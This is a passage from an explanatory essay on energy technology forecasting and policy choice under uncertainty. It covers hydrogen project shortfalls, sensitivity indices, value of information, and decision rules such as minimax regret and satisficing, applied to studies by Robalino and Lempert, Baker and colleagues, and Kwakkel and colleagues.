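The capacity that opened was 7% of what was first planned. Even this overstates how well the early plans did, because most of the capacity that opened came from projects announced later. Of the capacity announced by 2021, 86% was late, 14% disappeared from the records, and almost none opened on time. A final investment decision helped little. Among projects that had one in 2022 or were already under construction, only 8% of the capacity opened on schedule. The success rate for projects planned for 2022 was similar, at 6%.

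Odenweller and Ueckerdt blame rising costs, a shortage of buyers and slow or unclear policy. They add that the pandemic, high electricity prices and rising interest rates may have made these years unusually bad. But the next result was no better. IT:U's *Hydrogen project evaluation*, Ueckerdt's update with 2025 data, reports that companies delivered on time 4% of the capacity announced a year earlier (0.5 of 12.5 gigawatts). Capacity had still grown by more than 50% a year over five years.

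These figures test two assumptions in the 2022 hydrogen simulation. Its slower case used average EU growth of 50% a year, close to the later worldwide rate. It also assumed companies would complete 30% of the projects at the feasibility stage in time for 2023, but none of the projects at that stage in 2021 or 2022 opened on time.

Plans for 2030 are shrinking too. In 2026 the IEA reported that the amount of hydrogen that announced projects could produce in 2030 had fallen by 10 million tonnes to 27 million, and that companies had committed to only 4.3 million of that. Even so, capital spending on low-emissions hydrogen nearly doubled in 2025 to almost $7 billion, according to the IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review 2026* (2026).

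Odenweller and Ueckerdt also estimate that, without carbon pricing, completing all 422 gigawatts announced for 2030 would take $1.3 trillion in subsidies. This estimate may never be tested, because if governments do not pay that much, a shortfall in 2030 will not show whether it was right.

### What a wrong model does to a ranking

A sensitivity index describes a model, and it describes the real technology only as well as the model does. The reactor example shows how far apart the two can be. It assumed that cost falls with production. Suppose instead that cost falls with the number of years the reactor has been on the market, by 10% or 20% every 2.2 years, however many units anyone builds. This matches the average pace in the original example, and the average cost after ten years is almost the same, 57.2 instead of 58.3. The first-order indices are not:

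| Input | Cost falls with production | Cost falls with years on the market |
|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Funding | 0.36 | 0 |
| Delay | 0.19 | 0.31 |

Funding goes from ranking second to having no effect. If production had always doubled every 2.2 years, the two rules could not be told apart by hindcasting, as is also true of Wright's and Moore's laws.

Running the first model a million times would make its index for funding more precise but would not test whether cost depends on production. Similarly, a precise index for nuclear cost in GCAM is no reason to trust GCAM over MARKAL_US, where nuclear cost had almost no effect.

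An analyst can include some of this doubt in the calculation by treating the choice of rule as a fourth input. If both rules are equally likely, the first-order index for funding falls to 0.11, below the delay's 0.24. The rule has a first-order index of almost zero, because both rules give about the same average cost, but its total index is 0.11, nearly all of it from interaction with funding. An analyst who compared only the two models' average forecasts would miss this effect. This approach covers only the rules that somebody has thought of. Atouife and Jenkins argue that modellers should examine the structure of a learning model as closely as its learning rate.

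### Choosing without predicting

Modellers often argue that a model can help people make a choice even if it predicts badly. RAND's analysts made this argument when sceptics challenged them over the Falklands.

The reply holds if the error affects every option alike. A model that puts the reactor's cost 30% too high under both policies still shows correctly which policy makes the reactor cheaper. The solar projections did not meet this condition. Way and colleagues note that the same models were more accurate for established technologies such as fossil fuels, so the models' errors made solar look worse than its competitors. A government that used the models only to compare solar with coal would still have been misled.

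The reply also fails if the model is wrong about how a lever works. The following costs start from the lower learning rate, the smaller budget and the four-year delay:

| Policy | Cost falls with production | Cost falls with years on the market |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 82.7 | 75.2 |
| Larger budget | 68.4 | 75.2 |
| No delay | 72.9 | 62.2 |

The larger budget is better under the first rule and the quicker licence under the second, so the ministry has to work out which rule is right even if it only wants to compare the two policies.

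Some choices hold up under either forecasting rule. Way and colleagues estimated a roughly 80% chance that replacing fossil fuels quickly would cost less than keeping the present energy system. They repeated the analysis with Moore's law in place of Wright's and reached similar conclusions. Both laws extend past cost declines into the future, so both forecasts could be wrong if those declines stop. But because the results are similar, a government can make this choice without knowing whether production or time drives the fall in cost.

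The two rules disagree about the reactor, and the most useful evidence would come from periods when production did not rise steadily over time. It would favour the quicker licence if similar reactors kept getting cheaper when there were few orders, and the larger budget if their cost fell only when construction picked up.

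## How decision makers use the results

A study of whether similar reactors get cheaper when few are ordered would take time and money. A ministry should pay for it only if the result could change what the ministry does, and a sensitivity index does not show whether it could.

### What it is worth to know an input

In the eight-run example, the reactor reaches a cost of 50 only with both the higher learning rate and the larger budget. Suppose the larger budget costs the ministry an extra $30 million, and reaching the threshold is worth $50 million. If the two learning rates are equally likely, funding the reactor brings in $25 million on average. The ministry declines because that is $5 million less than the extra funding.

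If the ministry knew the learning rate before choosing a budget, it would pay for the larger budget only when the rate was 20%, and gain $20 million. There is a 50% chance of this, so it would gain $10 million on average instead of nothing. The value of information about the learning rate is therefore $10 million, which is the most the ministry should pay for a study that determines the rate.

The larger budget has a 50% chance of success with or without the delay, so the ministry declines it either way. Information about the delay therefore has no value for this decision, even though the delay explains about 19% of the variance in cost.

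The general formula is

value of knowing X_i = E[max over a of E(u | X_i)] − max over a of E(u)

Here u is the payoff and a is the action. The first term is the average payoff when the decision maker learns input i before choosing, and the second is the average payoff of the best choice without that knowledge.

Information is worth most when the decision is close. Without a study, the ministry would fund the reactor if it put the chance of the higher learning rate above 60%. Knowing the rate is worth $2 million when that chance is 10%, a maximum of $12 million when it is 60%, and $3 million when it is 90%.

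Real studies are also imperfect. A pilot project that identifies the learning rate correctly 80% of the time would be worth $5 million at even odds. One that is right 60% of the time would be worth nothing, because even after a favourable result the ministry would only expect to break even.

Learning two facts together can be valuable even when learning either one alone is worthless. If the threshold were 40, the reactor would also need to avoid the delay to succeed. Good news about either the learning rate or the delay would raise the chance of success to only 50%, which is too low to justify the budget. Knowing both would be worth $5 million.

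Straub, Betz and colleagues (2025), in *Sensitivity measures for engineering and environmental decision support*, describe how Switzerland compared three possible sites for storing nuclear waste underground, partly by the chance that erosion would expose the waste within a million years. An uncertain factor with a large effect on that chance might not change which site is best, while one with a smaller effect might. They also distinguish what a study could reveal, such as how much water a levee can hold back, from pure chance, such as the height of the worst future flood.

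Analysts have used this measure mainly in medicine and much less in engineering. Borgonovo and Cillo (2017), in *Deciding with Thresholds*, point out that the usual measures of importance do not show whether an event could change a decision, such as whether to launch a space mission. Even in research on real options (the value of being able to choose later), Kozlova and Yeomans found that the few global sensitivity analyses all used variance.

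A first-order index measures how much knowing an input's true value would help someone who must give a single estimate of the cost and is penalized by the square of the error. The index is therefore a value of information for that task. Borgonovo, Hazen and colleagues (2021), in *Probabilistic sensitivity measures as information value*, use this connection to ask which measure suits which purpose. A ministry deciding whether to fund a reactor has a different task from someone estimating its cost, so it needs a different ranking of the inputs.

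### Four rules for choosing

The calculation so far used expected value, the average payoff weighted by probability. Decision makers who do not trust the probabilities can use other rules:

- **Worst case:** choose the option whose worst payoff is the least bad.
- **Minimax regret:** choose the option whose largest regret is smallest. Regret is the best payoff available in a given future minus the payoff of the option chosen.
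- **Satisficing:** set a payoff that is good enough, and choose the option that reaches it in the most futures.

Each rule can lead to a different choice. In this invented example, the payoffs are in millions of dollars, the three futures are equally likely, and a payoff of 25 is good enough. The choice under each rule is in bold.

| Option | Reactor cost falls fast | Falls slowly | Does not fall | Average | Worst payoff | Largest regret | Futures paying at least 25 |
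|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large reactor programme | 100 | 15 | −40 | **25** | −40 | 45 | 1 |
| Small reactor programme | 60 | 20 | −20 | 20 | −20 | **40** | 1 |
| Quicker licence only | 30 | 30 | −15 | 15 | −15 | 70 | **2** |
| Improve the grid instead | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | **5** | 95 | 0 |

An awkward result of minimax regret is that removing a rejected option can change the choice between the remaining ones. Here the rule had rejected the grid, but without it the best payoff when cost does not fall is −15 instead of 5. The large reactor programme's greatest regret drops from 45 to 25, so the rule now picks it over the small one.

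The best choice under satisficing depends on what payoff counts as good enough. If the ministry would accept a payoff of 5, improving the grid meets that threshold in all three futures and becomes the best choice.

A robust strategy performs acceptably compared with the alternatives across a wide range of futures. Analysts usually measure this with a regret or satisficing rule, which they must choose before they can call a strategy robust. Sarma and colleagues recommend some AI policies whether AGI arrives early or late, but these policies are robust only in a looser sense.

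### Carrots and sticks

Economists generally prefer a carbon tax to subsidies for clean technology, because a tax makes emitters pay for the harm they cause and lets them choose which technology to use. In *Carrots and sticks for new technology*, Robalino and Lempert (2000) compared a tax, a subsidy, both, and neither to find out when adding a subsidy to a tax makes sense.

The model simulates many producers, each choosing among technologies with high, medium and low emissions. Producers do not know how well a new technology will suit them, so they ask others who have used it. The technology also gets cheaper as more producers adopt it. Early buyers therefore help later ones without being paid for it, and a subsidy can compensate them.

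Both policies follow fixed rules:

- The tax starts at $100 per ton of carbon (about $27 per ton of carbon dioxide) and rises by 5% a year, as long as it does not exceed the damage from additional emissions. If the world economy shrinks, the tax returns to $100 and starts rising again.
- The subsidy pays 40% of the cost of low-emission technology. It ends permanently once such technology has more than half the market, or if its share is still below 20% after 15 years.

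The model has more than 40 parameters, about 30 of them deeply uncertain. Robalino and Lempert kept only combinations of parameter values that roughly reproduced the energy markets and emissions of 1995. They also required that no technology grow from 1% to 50% of the market in less than 20 years. A genetic algorithm, which repeatedly combines and alters the best candidates, found 1,611 combinations that met both conditions. Mid-century emissions varied more than tenfold across them.

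The tax alone and the combination consistently did better than the subsidy alone or no policy. To compare the two leading policies, Robalino and Lempert varied five inputs and held the rest at their averages. Four describe adoption: how much cost falls with use, how widely producers share their experience, how much they dislike risk, and how much their preferences differ. The fifth is the damage from climate change. Robalino and Lempert measured each policy's regret in world economic output from 1995 to 2045.

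The tax alone was better when barriers to adoption or climate damage were low, and the combination was better otherwise. When the combination was the wrong choice, its regret was fairly small, while the tax alone could have a large regret.

Because of that difference, a government can prefer the combination without being confident about the barriers. Robalino and Lempert put the necessary odds at about 1 to 2, or a probability of one third. A calculation with assumed losses gives the same figure. Suppose the loss is 2 units from leaving out a useful subsidy and 1 unit from adding a useless one. If p is the probability that the subsidy is useful, adding it is better when 2p > 1 − p, which means p is more than one third.

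Robalino and Lempert then had the computer look for counterexamples. A genetic algorithm searched the full range of all the inputs for futures in which the tax alone did better, and examined about 5,000 points. Apart from the exceptions already known, it found three kinds:

1. Producers learn nothing from one another.
2. They learn a little, but all have the same preferences.
3. Energy costs have no effect on economic growth.

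The first two fit the original finding, since they describe worlds with low barriers. The third is a separate condition, probably because a subsidy adds less when the tax does not slow growth. At some other points, chance made the results vary too much to tell which policy was better. This kind of search is useful because it looks for evidence against the conclusion in parts of the model that the first comparison left out, but it cannot find errors in the model's form. In earlier work by the same team, where climate damage depended on each year's emissions instead of the amount of carbon dioxide in the air, the combination did less well.

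Robalino and Lempert also admit that some inputs are hard to relate to the real world. In their model, producers question one another at random, which is almost certainly a poor description of how companies share information. The evidence on cost is better supported. If producers dislike risk and have different preferences, the combination still performs best even when use lowers cost only about a sixth as strongly as estimated for gas turbines.

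### Discarding research portfolios

A government that funds research into several technologies has to decide which experts to believe. Baker, Bosetti and Salo (2020), in *Robust portfolio decision analysis*, used the UMass, Harvard and FEEM surveys, whose results differ on what research money would achieve. They considered a low, medium or high research budget for each of solar power, nuclear power, biofuels, electricity from biomass, and carbon capture, which makes 3⁵ = 243 possible portfolios.

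Each survey gives a probability distribution for the technologies' future costs and efficiencies under each portfolio. The team ran GCAM with 1,000 combinations of these values to find the cost of limiting warming to about 2°C. They then reweighted those runs to match each distribution and added the cost of the research, multiplied by four to reflect what society gives up to pay for it.

One portfolio dominates another if its expected cost is no higher under any of the three surveys and lower under at least one. The dominated portfolio's average expected cost is never lower, however much weight a government gives each survey, so the government can discard that portfolio without deciding which experts are right.

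Baker and colleagues list 13 portfolios that survive. (By their published costs, another portfolio beats three of these under all three surveys, but removing those three does not change the main result.) All of them have a high budget for electricity from biomass and at least a medium budget for nuclear power. The common decision rules pick different portfolios from the list:

| Rule | Solar | Nuclear | Biofuels | Biomass power | Carbon capture | Expected cost under Harvard, FEEM and UMass (trillions of dollars) |
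|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weight on each survey | Low | Medium | Medium | High | Medium | 21.8, 24.4, 15.2 |
| Minimax regret | Medium | Medium | High | High | Medium | 21.5, 24.2, 16.2 |
| Best worst case | High | Medium | Low | High | High | 21.3, 22.7, 20.0 |

The worst-case rule guards against the possibility that the FEEM survey is right, since the target is most expensive under that survey. If the UMass survey is right instead, following the rule costs almost $5 trillion more than equal weighting.

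People who disagree about the surveys could start by funding the two technologies that every surviving portfolio supports. They could then pay for more evidence on solar power and biofuels, where the best budget depends most on which survey they believe. By the same reasoning as in value-of-information analysis, a study of biomass power would be less useful because it is less likely to change the budget.

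The result holds even though the three surveys disagree, but Baker and colleagues used only one energy model and one climate target. Running the analysis in WITCH, where biofuels mattered most under an emissions cap, might well leave a different set of portfolios. Baker and colleagues suggest treating each model as another source of beliefs, which would be a stronger test but would probably leave fewer technologies supported in every surviving portfolio.

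### Plans with warning signs

A government can also make a plan robust by arranging to change it. Kwakkel, Haasnoot and Walker (2016), in *Comparing Robust Decision-Making and Dynamic Adaptive Policy Pathways for model-based decision support*, describe the main parts of such an adaptive plan:

- A **tipping point** is a condition under which the current policy stops meeting its goals.
- A **signpost** is something to monitor, such as the cost of each new reactor.
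- A **trigger** is the signpost value at which the government acts.
- **Prearranged responses** either correct the policy, protect it from a threat, or take advantage of good news.

Planners draw the possible sequences of policies like a railway map. In one illustration by Kwakkel and colleagues, the current policy fails after four years and planners have four ways to replace it. Two should last a century in every climate scenario. A third lasts only about five more years, and the fourth needs replacing or supplementing only if climate change is severe. A cheap policy that won't last long can be a sensible start if planners can still switch to the better ones later.

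An adaptive plan can turn the ministry's expected loss in the first example into an expected gain. Suppose the ministry spends $10 million of the $30 million on a few early units, which reveal the learning rate, and spends the rest only if the rate is 20%. Half the time it gains $20 million, and half the time it loses $10 million. It gains $5 million on average, compared with an average loss of $5 million if it commits the whole budget at the start.

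The plan works only if the ministry stops paying after bad news. By then, the project may have employees, suppliers and supporters in parliament. If there is a 50% chance that the ministry pays the other $20 million anyway, the average gain falls to zero. The subsidy in the carrots-and-sticks study has the same weakness, because the model assumes that a later government would end it after 15 years of failure.

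Kwakkel and colleagues compared this approach with robust decision making on an invented stretch of river based on the Waal in the Netherlands. Robust decision making tests candidate plans in many futures, uses scenario discovery to find where they fail, and revises them. Kwakkel and colleagues concluded that the two approaches complement each other, because robust decision making is good at finding weaknesses and the map of policies is a natural way to respond to them. They also criticised robust decision making for leaving many choices to the analyst without guidance, so that early choices can affect the final result.

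One rule helps planners decide when to act on an uncertain factor. If the factor appears in every description of failure, planners should deal with it from the start. If it appears in only one, they can monitor it and respond when necessary.

### Who has used these methods

Some of the clearest practical uses are in water planning. The US Bureau of Reclamation and the states that share the Colorado River used robust decision making to study what could cause their water supply to fail. The analysis helped rival users agree on the supply's main weaknesses and on plans that adapt to them. A study for four neighbouring cities in North Carolina linked decisions about daily operations and new infrastructure to the changing risk of a shortage instead of to fixed rules.

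Much of the work in technology policy has come from research programmes. The US Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation sponsored *A new decision sciences for complex systems* (Lempert, 2002), which set out the methods behind the carrots-and-sticks study of taxes and subsidies. The European Research Council helped to fund Baker and colleagues, who call their energy portfolio a proof of concept. Neither the carrots-and-sticks study nor the portfolio study reports a law or a research budget that changed as a result. *Supporting Climate-Related Decisions Under Uncertainty*, a chapter from 2025, still uses the carrots-and-sticks example to demonstrate robust decision making, 25 years after the original study.

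Trancik and colleagues write that research is beginning to inform energy investment, but that many findings never reach the people who decide. They suggest this is partly because the models may be too expensive, inconvenient or opaque for many users. Officials also respond to interests that the models leave out. A ministry might keep funding a weak project because of the jobs it provides, even if its officials understand the analysis.

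Presenting the results is also difficult. Trancik and colleagues warn that showing officials every probability might be counterproductive, while showing only some of the results can pass on the analyst's biases. They recommend simpler models that run quickly enough for officials to change the assumptions themselves, and they want analysts to design the tools with the people who will use them. Simpler models are also easier to test against data, though they may leave out something important.

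There is little evidence that scenario and sensitivity analysis lead to better decisions, though researchers have run a few laboratory and field evaluations of how people use the tools. *Value of Information in Portfolio Decision Analysis* compares ways of choosing projects and finds that a government or company may be able to get most of the benefit of a full analysis in much less time. But it measures that benefit on simulated portfolios, where the researcher knows each project's true value. A real ministry can't measure it the same way because nobody knows what the rejected projects would have achieved.

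A good outcome does not prove that the decision was good. At even odds, the ministry in the first example should decline to fund the reactor, even though funding it would make money half the time. Researchers would need many similar decisions, some made with an analysis and some without, to measure the analysis's effect. Trancik and colleagues compare technology forecasting with weather forecasting, where better methods have saved many billions of dollars. Weather forecasters find out within days whether they were right, while a ministry may wait twenty years for the result of one research programme.

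### Expected value against robustness

The track record cannot show which rule leads to better decisions, so the case for each rests mostly on argument. One argument for expected value is that a government makes thousands of decisions, and if their results are largely independent, choosing the highest average each time should leave it better off in the long run. The government can still be cautious about large losses by giving them more weight in the payoffs. Expected value also avoids the odd behaviour of minimax regret, since removing the grid from the list would not change which of the two reactor programmes ranks higher.

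Robust satisficing is the rule of seeking an acceptable result in as many futures as possible. *Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2022) discusses the challenge that this rule may rely on hidden probabilities, because an analyst who counts futures must decide which ones to include and how much weight to give each. In the eight-run example, the larger budget reaches a cost of 50 in half of its runs. If the analyst adds a learning rate of zero, as the history of nuclear power suggests, the budget succeeds in only a third of its runs and looks less robust, although the reactor is the same.

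The other objection to satisficing is that a government has no clear reason to settle for a good enough result, since it could care about robustness and still look for the best option. In the payoff table, payoffs of 30 and 100 both count as successes, so a government that satisfices gives the large programme no credit for the extra 70.

Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, argue that trying to maximise expected value can be self-deceptive when nobody knows the probabilities. They recommend deciding what result would be good enough, then choosing the option that achieves it under the widest set of circumstances. This suits a ministry responsible for the electricity supply, because a shortfall is far worse than a missed gain. It is less suitable for a research agency, which may want to accept many failures to get a few very large successes.

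The history of solar power partly supports the case for robustness methods. The projections that Way and colleagues collected were all far too pessimistic, so an expected value calculated from them would have been precise but badly wrong. Robustness methods protect a decision maker from trusting the wrong probabilities, but only within the range of futures the analysis includes. A robustness analysis that took its range from the same projections would also have missed what happened.

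In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Both the carrots-and-sticks study and the portfolio study calculate expected values, but under many sets of probabilities instead of one. Decision makers can use the payoff table the same way, by varying the chance that reactor costs do not fall and dividing the remaining probability equally between a fast and a slow fall. The large programme has the highest expected value if that chance is below 47%, the small programme if it is between 47% and 58%, and the grid if it is higher. An official who puts the chance at 40% would choose the large programme and one who puts it at 70% would choose the grid, so better evidence on reactor costs may be worth paying for.
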